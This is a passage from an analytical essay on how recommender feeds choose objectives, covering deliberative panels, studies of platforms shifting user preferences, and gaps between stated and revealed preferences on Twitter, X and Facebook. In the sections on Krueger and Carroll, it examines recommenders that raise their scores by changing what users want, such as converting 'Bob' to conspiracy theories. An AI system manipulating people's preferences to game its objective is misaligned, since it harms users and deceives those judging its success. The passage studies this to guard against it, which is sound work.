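A platform that held such a deliberation would need to turn the result into something engineers can optimise. Nobody has done this for a feed, so the following procedure is a proposal, and all its figures are invented.

The participants shouldn't set the ranking weights directly. As X's code shows, a weight partly compensates for how rare a response is, and nobody can tell from a number like 20 what a feed will look like. They can judge outcomes instead, which makes four steps possible:

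1. Participants decide which aim comes first and what the platform may not sacrifice for it. A video service's panel might put worthwhile time first, but insist that at least 15% of videos come from creators the user doesn't already follow. If members want different minimums, the panel can use the median.
2. Researchers choose a metric for each aim, such as the share of videos that users later call worth their time. They show panel members pairs of real feeds and check that the metric favours the feeds the members prefer.
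3. The company states its own limits before any testing. Here it says that it can't accept a fall of more than 5% in visits.
4. Engineers try several weights in A/B tests, discard any that break a limit, and launch the one that does best on the main aim.

The tests might produce these results:

| Weight on "worth my time" | Videos rated worthwhile | From unfollowed creators | Change in visits |
|---|---|---|---|
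| 0 | 50% | 18% | None |
| 5 | 56% | 17% | −1% |
| 10 | 60% | 16% | −4% |
| 20 | 63% | 12% | −7% |

A weight of 20 breaks both limits, so the service adopts 10. If the company had refused to lose more than 2% of visits, the weight would have been 5, and anyone reading the results could see that the stricter limit had lowered the share of worthwhile videos by four percentage points.

The order of the steps matters. When Facebook demoted posts that users thought were bad for the world, sessions fell, and the company weakened the demotion. If a panel and the company had agreed beforehand on how large a drop in sessions to accept for the improvement, the company would have had less to negotiate internally.

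Parts of this procedure already exist. Stray and colleagues describe how to get from a value to a metric, and Lee and colleagues built people's priorities into an algorithm for food donations, although they used modelling and voting rather than deliberation. DeSiRe, an EU-funded project, plans to ask people for their preferences in situations such as elections and health crises, and to develop recommendation algorithms that balance risks to public debate against free expression. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project will build open-source copies of social media platforms, which would let researchers try the algorithms without a company's permission.

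### Who frames the discussion

Whoever convenes a deliberation decides what it is about. Bacchi (2024), who studies how policies define the problems they claim to solve, argues that such forums are "invariably limited" by how the organisers frame the issue, and that their recommendations will reflect those limits. A company could leave the aim of helping people spend less time on its service out of a deliberation, just as it could leave it off a ballot.

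The climate assemblies illustrate the problem. BIT acknowledged afterwards that it had not told participants how well each option was likely to work. They therefore had no evidence about whether downranking stifles discussion, but rejected it because they believed it would. The convener can also shape how others understand a verdict. BIT had earlier reported that the assemblies wanted Meta to "curb the spread" of problematic climate content, but its fuller account said they generally opposed reducing the spread and preferred to inform users.

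Independent advisers can make the briefing fairer. In the forum on bullying, an outside committee vetted the briefing, and more than 80% of participants thought it was balanced. But people who have just learned about a subject can't easily tell what a briefing left out. A better safeguard is to let users propose options before the panel meets. Blacksky, a small social network, lets members post statements for others to vote on, and voters can add their own. *What Happens When You Have a Choice?* (Coghill, 2026) explains that Blacksky has used this "People's Assembly" to discuss content labels, community guidelines and AI. Voting is open to members rather than limited to a random sample, so the most enthusiastic may dominate. But a platform could gather options this way and let a random panel decide.

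Organisers also influence what participants learn by choosing which questions go to the experts. With hundreds of participants and time for about ten questions, most of what people want to ask goes unanswered. In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) tested how well the chosen questions represented all participants.

Their standard is called justified representation. If 100 participants may ask 5 questions, any group of 20 with a shared concern is large enough to deserve one. The selection fails if at least 20 people would all have found the same proposed question closer to their concerns than any the experts answered. Its score is the size of the largest group with such a shared preference, divided by 20, so a neglected group of 30 gives a score of 1.5. A selection meets the standard if its score is below 1.

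De and colleagues applied this to 12 sessions, including two each from Meta's 2023 and 2024 forums. The moderators' selections failed in six. The worst case was a 2023 session with 293 participants and 11 questions, where the score of 2.2 corresponds to a neglected group of about 60 people, enough to deserve two questions. In three of the 12 sessions, the moderator's selection scored worse than the average random selection.

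An optimisation program that chose from the participants' own questions scored below 0.53 every time. A language model that wrote summary questions did well when the researchers generated 100 sets and kept the best, but its average set failed in three sessions. De and colleagues had no direct data on which questions people would have liked, so they estimated this from how similar each question was in meaning to the one a person had proposed. The exact scores are therefore uncertain. Stanford's platform now includes both the test and the selection methods, and requiring organisers to publish the score would be easy.

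### Whether a panel can speak for billions

A platform with more users doesn't need a much larger sample. A simple random sample of 1,000 people estimates a percentage to within about 3 points, 19 times out of 20, whether it represents a million users or three billion. Estimates for subgroups are less precise because each has fewer participants. Meta's largest forum had about 200 people per country on average, which gives a margin of about 7 points for each country. The true margins are somewhat wider because people in the same discussion group influence each other.

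A more serious problem is that people who accept an invitation may differ systematically from those who decline, as Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone note in *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*. This non-response bias is probably worse than in surveys, because a deliberation takes a weekend instead of one tap, and the people who give up a weekend may be unusually interested in politics.

Others drop out along the way. *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019) reports that organisers of an online deliberation in Singapore began with a representative pool but couldn't keep it representative. The paper recommends inviting extra people from groups that tend to leave, such as those less comfortable with technology. For the forum on bullying, Stanford's platform assigned 7,863 people to discussion rooms, about a fifth more than the number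 Meta counts as its sample. They spent 19,060 hours in those rooms. Even if people in the final sample accounted for all of that time, they averaged less than three hours each, out of five scheduled. They also had plenary sessions, but describing them as "informed" may still be an overstatement.

Organisers can improve recruitment. Meta, for example, offers participants technology, internet access and childcare when they need them. Even an imperfect sample is likely to be more varied than the handful of employees who would otherwise make the decision. But organisers should compare those who took part with those who declined, and should not claim to know the preferences of billions of people to within a percentage point or two.

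Simulating participants with AI hasn't solved the problem either. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this approach against a 2017 deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each AI model, the researchers built 498 simulated participants from real people's answers to the first survey. The simulations reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. Letting the simulated participants debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than keeping them apart.

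### After the panel goes home

Participants may drift back to their old opinions once they return to their usual feeds and friends. Before-and-after figures from a single weekend, like those from the forum on bullying, can't rule this out. Supporters of deliberation can reply that a considered judgement keeps its value even if people later forget the reasons for it, just as a jury's verdict stands when the jurors can no longer recall the evidence. But a jury decides one case, while an objective affects the same people every day. A platform should therefore poll the panel and the control group again after six months and re-examine any aim that has lost support.

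A successful deliberation also makes the panel's views less representative of users as a whole. If support for putting worthwhile time first rises from 40% to 60% among participants, it is probably still about 40% among other users. A company that follows the panel is then overruling most of its users based on what they would think if they knew more, and users who never saw the arguments may reasonably resent this.

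One response is to let many more people deliberate. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman once proposed a national "Deliberation Day" before elections, and Gelauff and colleagues suggest that online moderation makes events on a larger scale affordable. In October 2025, their platform hosted an exercise for 3,028 people in 682 rooms. That is still far fewer people than use a large recommender system.

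Testing the panel's choice on people who weren't there seems more practical. The company could give the new ranking to a random group of users for several months, tell them why the panel chose it, and ask whether they want to keep it. If most don't, either they lack information the panel had, or the panel misjudged what the feed would be like to use every day. The company can't tell which from the survey alone, so it could send the results back to the panel and ask whether it would change its verdict.

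## The argument that platforms shape the preferences they measure

All of these methods, including deliberation, start from what users already want. A sceptic can object that the feed helped to produce those wants. The argument has three steps:

1. What a platform recommends affects what its users come to want.
2. The platform then finds out what they want, from their clicks, survey answers, instructions or votes.
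3. What it finds therefore partly reflects its own earlier choices, and can't independently justify them.

Suppose a video app fills its feeds with prank clips for two years and then asks users what they enjoy. Many say prank clips, and the company cites the survey in its defence. The answers may be honest, but if the app had shown woodworking lessons instead, many users might have said they enjoyed those. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a similar loop inside the software, in which recommendations shape behaviour that then becomes training data for the next version of the recommender.

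How much real feeds change people's preferences is an empirical question, and if the effect is tiny, the argument is valid but hardly matters. The argument also doesn't show that users are wrong about what they like, or that anyone else knows better. Some of their answers are good evidence of what they value. If users still ask for fewer prank clips after two years of watching them, the feed probably didn't cause that preference, unless they are just tired of the clips.

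### Exposure, resignation and the question itself

A preference can depend on the platform in at least three ways, and each needs a different check.

The most familiar effect is an induced preference shift, in which recommendations change what a user wants. For example, someone with no interest in chess sees a few games, starts to follow the players, and half a year later would miss chess if it left her feed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) warns that this can become a runaway loop, because people's preferences and behaviour affect each other. To detect such a shift, a platform has to compare her with similar people who had a different feed.

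People can also stop wanting things they never get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls this kind of preference adaptive. A user who would like news from her own town, but never sees any, may lose interest in it without being persuaded by anything in her feed, and report that she is satisfied. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster meant that people adapt without noticing, in reaction to the discomfort of wanting what they can't have, so she probably couldn't report the change in a survey.

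Adaptive preferences are a problem for anyone who judges a feed by how well it satisfies its users. Elster points out that if people's wants adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them. Yet the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach would still be better off with them. Not every adapted preference is a mistake, since it is often sensible to make the best of what is available. But a platform should find out what users think of the alternatives after they have had time to try them. A model of how exposure changes tastes may not help here because, as *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes* notes, general theories of preference change don't explain adaptive preferences well.

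People may have no preference until someone asks for one. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form preferences on the spot. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by the equivalent death rate. They may also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. In Popowski and colleagues' interviews, some people pasted the model's suggestions into their answers, so the interviews probably created preferences as well as recording them. Asking the same question in several ways shows which answers are stable.

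A constructed preference isn't necessarily false. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) imagines a frustrated lawyer whose colleague asks whether she always saw herself practicing law. Thinking about the question leads her to want to be a painter. The question helped create this desire, but the desire may be the best guide she has to how she should live.

### The incentive to change users

A platform can shift its users' preferences by accident, but doing so may also improve its software's score. Suppose a recommender is scored on how well it predicts clicks. It is right 90% of the time for half of its users and 50% of the time for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 70%. If the less predictable users leave in frustration, accuracy rises to 90% even though the recommender is no better at predicting anyone's clicks.

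*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes a change in who uses the service from a change in the interests of those who stay. Either change can improve a recommender's score without anyone intending it. Whether a recommender exploits this depends on how it learns. One that learns only from the immediate result of each recommendation shouldn't discover that causing either change can raise its score later.

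Krueger and colleagues tested the effect of adding a second layer of selection. In their simulated news site, seeing an article on a topic increased users' interest in that topic, and users became more loyal when the top article matched their interests. They trained 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Predictions became accurate sooner than without this selection, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. By the end, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

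The simulation shows that selection can strengthen the effect even if nobody changes the objective. Companies select in a similar way when they run A/B tests and keep the winners, so using short-sighted algorithms may not be enough to prevent the effect. The simulation can't show that real feeds have this effect, because the researchers built it so that recommendations would change users. Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating recommenders between separate environments, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not on the news site.

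They add that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from creating an incentive to keep those preferences fixed. A recommender with the second incentive would also have an incentive to hide good arguments from its users.

### Predicting a shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate these changes before they release a new recommender. Their method has four steps:

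1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can estimate their preferences and how these change.
2. Simulate the same users with the new recommender, and see where their preferences go.
3. Compare the result with two benchmarks: the preferences users started with, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed if the recommender had picked items at random.
4. Train the recommender to do well by all three sets of preferences.

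In the last step, the recommender gets credit for an item if the user likes it now, if she would have liked it at the start, and if she would have liked it after a spell with the random feed. The three count equally. Carroll and colleagues compared recommenders that maximise the immediate response with ones that plan ahead, using simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The figures are the total value of the items users chose, judged by each set of preferences:

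| | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate response, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Immediate response, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

A company that looked only at the first column would launch the second recommender. That recommender had shifted users' preferences to a part of the range where they were easier to satisfy, and what users now chose would have had no value to them under their original preferences. Adding the penalty fixed this, but engagement fell by 30% compared with unrestricted planning. That is more than the "slight" loss Carroll and colleagues describe, though engagement was only 8% below that of the ordinary short-term recommender.

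With real users, the platform would have to estimate the first column and both benchmarks. When the researchers used a learned model of users both to train and to evaluate the recommenders, the model still ranked the penalised one higher, but it gave the unpenalised one a sum of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. This overestimate is worrying because it makes a harmful recommender look safer than it is. The method also has to assume how preferences lead to choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish. The researchers had also made some simulated tastes more profitable than others to give the recommenders something to exploit.

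The "natural" benchmark is questionable too, because a random feed still influences people towards whatever creators upload most. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that the method penalises every departure from the benchmark, even though some users are glad their tastes have changed. Carroll and colleagues accept that the method will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders.

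### Eight definitions of success

Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what a system should aim for even if it could predict every shift in preferences perfectly. Standard models of decision-making assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores everything that might happen. In their framework, she has a different function for each state of mind she could be in, and the system's actions can move her from one state to another. Each function can score any event, including events that happen while she is in a different state, so someone has to decide which function's scores count.

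In the main example, a recommender system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially values each round of conspiracy theories at −100 and each round of being left alone at 10. One round of conspiracy theories converts him, after which he values them at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives, each based on his preferences in that round. Over two rounds, conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 = 0 and peace scores 20. Over three rounds, conspiracy theories score 100 and peace scores 30, so a system that plans at least three rounds ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise long-run engagement implicitly use this standard, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible selves and an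 irreversible change. If the system can keep the changed self more satisfied on average than it could ever keep the original, changing the person is optimal over a long enough period.

They compare eight definitions of success and find a serious cost in each:

| What the system maximises | Main cost |
|---|---|
| The score each self gives at the time | Rewards turning people into selves that are easy to please |
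| The score the final self gives to everything | Accepts any change that ends in approval |
| The score the initial self gives to everything | Holds people to preferences they might have outgrown |
| The scores of the selves they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people to develop further than that |
| The score at the time, but only if preferences develop as they would have anyway | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
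| The score for the next step only | Still permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| The score of one privileged self, such as a fully informed one | Someone has to choose that self |
| An outcome that no possible self thinks worse than inaction | Often allows only inaction |

A system that serves the user's initial self can still do harm, even though it can't raise its score by changing the preferences it is judged by. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

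Planning only one step ahead protects Bob, but it doesn't prevent clickbait, which brings an immediate reward and reduces the user's trust later. Only a system that plans further ahead can account for that loss.

### Which self to serve

To illustrate the choice with invented ratings, suppose feed A leaves a user's tastes as they are and feed B gradually changes them.

| | Rating by her original self | Rating by the later self that B produces |
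|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 6 | 6 |
| Feed B | 3 | 9 |

The average is 6 for both feeds, so giving her two selves an equal say doesn't settle anything.

**Initial preferences** favour A by 6 to 3. Judging by them protects her from manipulation, but it would also have kept her from most of what she has learned to enjoy. It also isn't obvious which preferences count as initial. If she joined at 14, few people would want her feed at 30 to serve the preferences she had then.

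Under **present preferences**, the better feed depends on how quickly B changes her. Over twelve months, A scores 12 × 6 = 72. If B changes her all at once after m months, it scores 3m + 9(12 − m) = 108 − 6m. B wins if it changes her in less than six months, and the sooner it does, the higher its total. This seems backwards, since a feed that transforms someone in a week deserves more suspicion than one that takes half a year.

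**Later endorsement** favours B, by 9 to 6. The later self is worth consulting because people often understand their lives better in hindsight, but B produced the later self that approves of it. Kanwal and Tran include later endorsement in their framework, but they also limit how far a system may move someone's preferences and don't let it raise the conflict between her short-term wants and her deeper values above a set level.

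**Preferences formed away from the platform** may support either feed. Under the 2022 method, A scores 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. If she would have kept her original tastes without the platform, B scores 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 and loses. If her tastes would have changed in the same way anyway, B scores 9 + 3 + 9 = 21 and wins. The result depends on how her tastes would have developed without the platform, which a platform can estimate for groups of users but never observe for her.

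A break from the feed might help reveal what users want without its influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to protect their "innate" preferences. It draws on psychological theories in which opinions drift back towards a baseline once the influence weakens. But a user who leaves the app will hear from her friends, her newspaper and other apps instead, so what she wants after a month away is not free of influence.

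The table can't show **whether she wants her preferences to change**. Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's preferences a meta-preference. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing out. If Feed B is full of string quartets that she has always wanted to appreciate, she may rate it 3 today and still choose it. If it is full of political outrage, she may refuse it *because* she expects to rate it 9 in a year.

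This last standard seems the most promising because it can treat the quartets and the outrage differently even when their ratings are identical. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a platform could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also let her correct what it has inferred about her, as Instagram now does.

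But consent of this kind requires the platform to predict the change, and the user to imagine being a person with different preferences. Meta-preferences are also open to influence, even if they are more stable than ordinary tastes. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her full approval.

### Telling education from manipulation

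Defenders of preference-based methods can reasonably reply to the sceptic that all preferences have social causes. Brown points out that people choose careers, restaurants and partners on the recommendation of others, and that these choices help to make them who they are. If someone comes to love jazz through her sister, that love is still her own. If influence were enough to discredit a preference, it would discredit every preference, including those that critics of feeds appeal to.

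A feed's influence can even help people understand themselves. Brown cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. So the sceptic has to explain why some influences are worse than others.

Ratings alone can't distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She hates the idea now but would be glad of it once she had some energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's, −100 for a nudge before the change and 100 after it. Many people would approve of the trainer, and only a conspiracy theorist would approve of what happens to Bob, but any rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases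 alike. A rule that distinguishes them has to take into account how the change happens.

One possible way to tell manipulation from self-development is by whether the person gave permission. Ashton and Franklin hold that manipulation happens without it, though not necessarily in secret. Diana may have hired the trainer to change her preferences, while Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. But children don't consent to learning to read, and few adults resent having been taught.

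Truth is another possible standard. Kanwal and Tran would forbid a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs affect what they want. This rules out converting Bob, but it doesn't help with tastes that don't rest on facts. For example, a feed can make someone fond of prank clips without showing them any false statements.

Brown proposes that recommendations should come with reasons. A partner who says "take the job, you'd be a great manager" gives a reason the listener can assess and perhaps reject, but feeds seldom include explanations, and users may guess wrongly why they see a post. In one of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of the neighbourhood she lives in. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her family.

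It also matters whether the change leaves people with more options. Someone who learns to love opera can still enjoy prank clips. But Kanwal and Tran worry that watching short, stimulating videos may reduce people's attention spans and make them less able to enjoy anything longer. They propose that when a system is unsure what someone wants, it should favour actions that keep that person's future choices open.

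The amount of change is a poorer test. Kanwal and Tran would cap the total gap, added up over time, between a person's preferences and those she would have had under some baseline. A one-point shift that lasts a year counts as much toward this cap as a six-point shift that lasts two months, so a lasting taste for opera can count against a feed as much as a brief, intense obsession. The cap would also count against education, which is supposed to have large and permanent effects. Kanwal and Tran recognise part of this problem, and suggest that the baseline for a teaching system might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. But their framework is a theoretical sketch, and they leave the baseline and the size of the cap for others to choose.

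A platform may earn more when its users become easier to predict, while teachers usually don't earn more when their pupils do. Not every change a platform causes is bad, but this incentive is a reason to demand more evidence for changes that also raise the platform's own metrics.

No single test separates the cases cleanly, but together the tests give a platform a better justification than the user's later approval. If the platform told the user how Feed B would probably change her tastes, got her agreement and made it easy to switch back, it could defend the feed without relying on the rating of 9 that the feed itself produced.

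## How far users' statements depart from their behaviour

Whether to ask people what they value or watch what they do matters only if the results differ, and often they don't. At Kuaishou, for example, Li and colleagues found that people interacted more with the videos they called satisfying. But at Facebook, users confirmed fewer than half of the matches that the company's old rules made between videos and their interests. The size of the gap seems to depend a great deal on the type of content and on exactly what people are asked.

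### Twitter in February 2023

The best-known comparison is an audit of Twitter, published in a journal in 2025 as *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Smitha Milli and five co-authors recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. Each user installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them and covered the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed.

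Participants then saw both sets of tweets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like this author's when they used Twitter (yes, no or indifferent) and how the tweet made them feel. If it was political, they also said how far left or right it leaned, whether the author was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their view of each side.

Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. But users rated the tweets it selected only 0.06 standard deviations above the chronological ones, and the political tweets it selected 0.18 below. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement feed would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time, or 45% if both were political. These differences are small, but if attention is a good guide to what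 people want, a ranking that holds their attention for longer should do much better than 52%.

The audit compared two feeds, not each person's answers with their clicks. A ranking that predicted badly would also score close to the chronological feed, even if people's words and behaviour didn't conflict. The result for political tweets is harder to explain this way, though it may matter that people had chosen the accounts in the chronological feed, while Twitter also recommended accounts they didn't follow.

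The result is also dated, because Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023 and X's 2026 code predicts about sixty. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

The researchers then built a third feed from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the ten highest, breaking ties at random. This stated-preference feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan, mainly because tweets from the opposing side disappeared. It contained less political hostility towards the reader's own side, but attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both feeds.

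These results come from a pool of only about twenty tweets per person, from which each feed took ten. A reader who said yes to six would get four she hadn't asked for, and one who said yes to fifteen would get a random ten of those. Half of the pool came from the engagement ranking, so if every tweet from the other side was angry, a reader who wanted a civil one couldn't choose it. A platform with thousands of candidates might produce a quite different feed from the same preferences. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility towards opponents fell sharply, and readers didn't see more from their own side. So some of the remaining hostility came from the random tie-breaking rather than from what people had said they wanted.

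### Which behaviour counts

More recent data from X suggest that some kinds of behaviour match what people say they value much better than others. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They asked each person about Schwartz's 19 basic values and used a language model to measure how strongly posts expressed the same values. They calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings of the values match and −1 if one reverses the other.

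People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values in the posts that X's ranking moved up had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The figures for users' own actions varied a good deal:

| Correlation with the person's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
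| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts that X's ranking moved up | −0.23 | −0.04 |

A repost usually endorses something, but a reply may start an argument. Epstein and colleagues suggest that X's ranking learns from these arguments and shows users, particularly Democrats, more posts to argue with. They haven't tested this causally, and they recorded only 961 actions by 149 users. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies.

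A person's values are also an unreliable guide to what she wants in her feed. In their slider experiment, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that people often don't want to read about the values they hold in their own lives.

### Twenty people who had a gap

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half of the posts came from sources such as reliable news outlets, fact-checkers and science magazines, and the other half came from unreliable outlets, conspiracy pages and fiercely partisan pages. Participants then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins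 to the better sources but didn't react to them noticeably more often.

The researchers counted a gap if someone reacted to a low-quality post in the first task but gave that type of post one coin or none in the second. They wanted to interview people about their gaps, so they excluded the four who didn't have one. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is. Its recruitment figures imply that 34 of the 38 people who got that far had one, but the criterion was very easy to meet. People had ten coins to divide among eight posts, an average of 1.25 each, so nearly everyone would give some low-quality post one coin or none. A single reaction to that type of post in the first task then counted as a gap, even if the person was tapping at random.

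Kim and colleagues obtained usable interviews from twenty people. Each participant chose one of three invented users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), described the values that should guide that user's feed, and built the feed from a set of 15 posts. The researchers compared each feed with the same posts ranked by their original engagement on Facebook, using a similarity measure that gives more weight to the top of each list. On average, the curated feeds were less similar to the engagement ranking than random feeds were, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If participants had ignored popularity, their feeds should have been about as similar to that ranking as the random ones, so they evidently preferred posts that had drawn less engagement.

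Participants answered for an invented user instead of describing their own habits, which was meant to stop them from giving answers that made them look good. But what they think a fictional 18-year-old ought to read may have little to do with what they want to read themselves. The engagement order came from Facebook users at large, not from the participants, so the comparison is between one group's ideals for an imaginary person and another group's reactions.

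### Bias in quick choices

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether people show more bias when they choose quickly. In their first experiment, 981 people picked four films from a list of 42. Each film was recommended by a stranger whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a much calmer clock. The rushed group was 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the name suggested someone like themselves, compared with 1.4 points for the unhurried group.

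A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant preference for their own group at either speed. But in both experiments, recommenders trained on rushed choices were more biased than those trained on unhurried ones. In the first, the rushed-choice recommenders ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, compared with about one place for the unhurried. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9.

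Agan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. They had 662 American users share their screens with an interviewer and rate how much they wanted to see each friend's post among the first 60 items in their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Among posts with the same rating, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. In India, where the researchers studied 200 users and compared Hindus with Muslims, the difference was 1.11 places. They found no detectable bias in "People You May Know", Facebook's list of suggested friends. People say they choose new friends more carefully than they choose posts to read.

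For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had liked or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the posts that users said they most wanted to see and 59.9% of those they had reacted to, with the first ten posts Facebook showed them in between at 50.5%. Facebook's ranking partly accounts for the 59.9%, however, because people can react only to posts they have seen.

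Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, may have affected participants' ratings. Few people want to tell an interviewer that they would rather skip their Black friends' posts. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about race, and that none of the 50 people they asked had guessed. To hide a bias, a participant would also have had to keep a running tally of ratings for each group across dozens of posts. These are good points, but their other argument, that the same bias should have affected the results for "People You May Know", is weaker. Participants in that part rated how familiar each person was, not how much they wanted that person as a friend, so they had no need to adjust their answers to seem fair.

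### Race and politics

According to Agan and colleagues' results, ranking by what people say they want would make feeds more mixed by race and religion. In the Twitter audit, it made them less mixed by politics. The audit's explanation is that people's dislike of political opponents is partly deliberate and not only a reflex. On reflection, a white user may not want to see fewer posts from her Black friends, but a Democrat may still not want to read Republicans.

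The difference might also come from the posts. The Facebook users rated posts by their friends, while many of the political tweets were angry, so the Twitter users may have been rejecting the tone rather than the party.

A third possibility is that both groups gave the answers that sounded best. Many Americans will readily admit to avoiding the other party, but very few will admit to avoiding another race. This difference in what people admit would produce the same pattern even if both dislikes were equally deliberate. Kim and colleagues' participants, who were choosing for somebody else, built feeds about as politically mixed as those ordered by engagement. But the researchers had balanced the set of posts, so the participants' choices don't settle the matter.

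### Four explanations

The explanation most favourable to surveys is weak self-control. If impulse (system 1) drives users' scrolling against their considered preferences (system 2), as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform should rely on what users say they want. The best evidence for this explanation comes from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, described in *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). Some participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and social media use in the group offered it fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they only wanted to sound disciplined.

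Allcott and colleagues used these results and an economic model to estimate that participants would have used social media 31% less without self-control problems. These problems accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers had guided people through setting their limits, and think the tool would have had less effect without this guidance.

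This is strong evidence of how much time people spend on a platform, but weaker evidence of which posts they want to see. People can also misjudge their own self-control. Researchers quoted by Nautilus argue that the large majority of users aren't addicted to social media "even if they feel that way".

A second explanation is that people are answering a different question from the one their behaviour answers. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, showed how much the wording matters. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read various articles and how much they would "ideally" want to, and trained a separate model on each set of answers. They then gave 6,488 new participants one article each, chosen by one of the models or at random. If the groups were of equal size, the two models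 disagreed about the best article for nearly six people in ten. The results for those people were:

| | "Actual" model | "Ideal" model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (1 to 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (1 to 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People given the "ideal" article also said they would pay 19% more for the service. Both models had learned from what people said, so this result doesn't show that stated preferences are a better guide than behaviour. Changing one word in the question was enough to change the answers, and the answers about what people "actually" wanted predicted their choices better. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish between questions about a video someone has just watched, their longer-term interests and their values. The Twitter audit asked whether people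 wanted more tweets like a certain author's, which is a different decision from whether to read one of them now.

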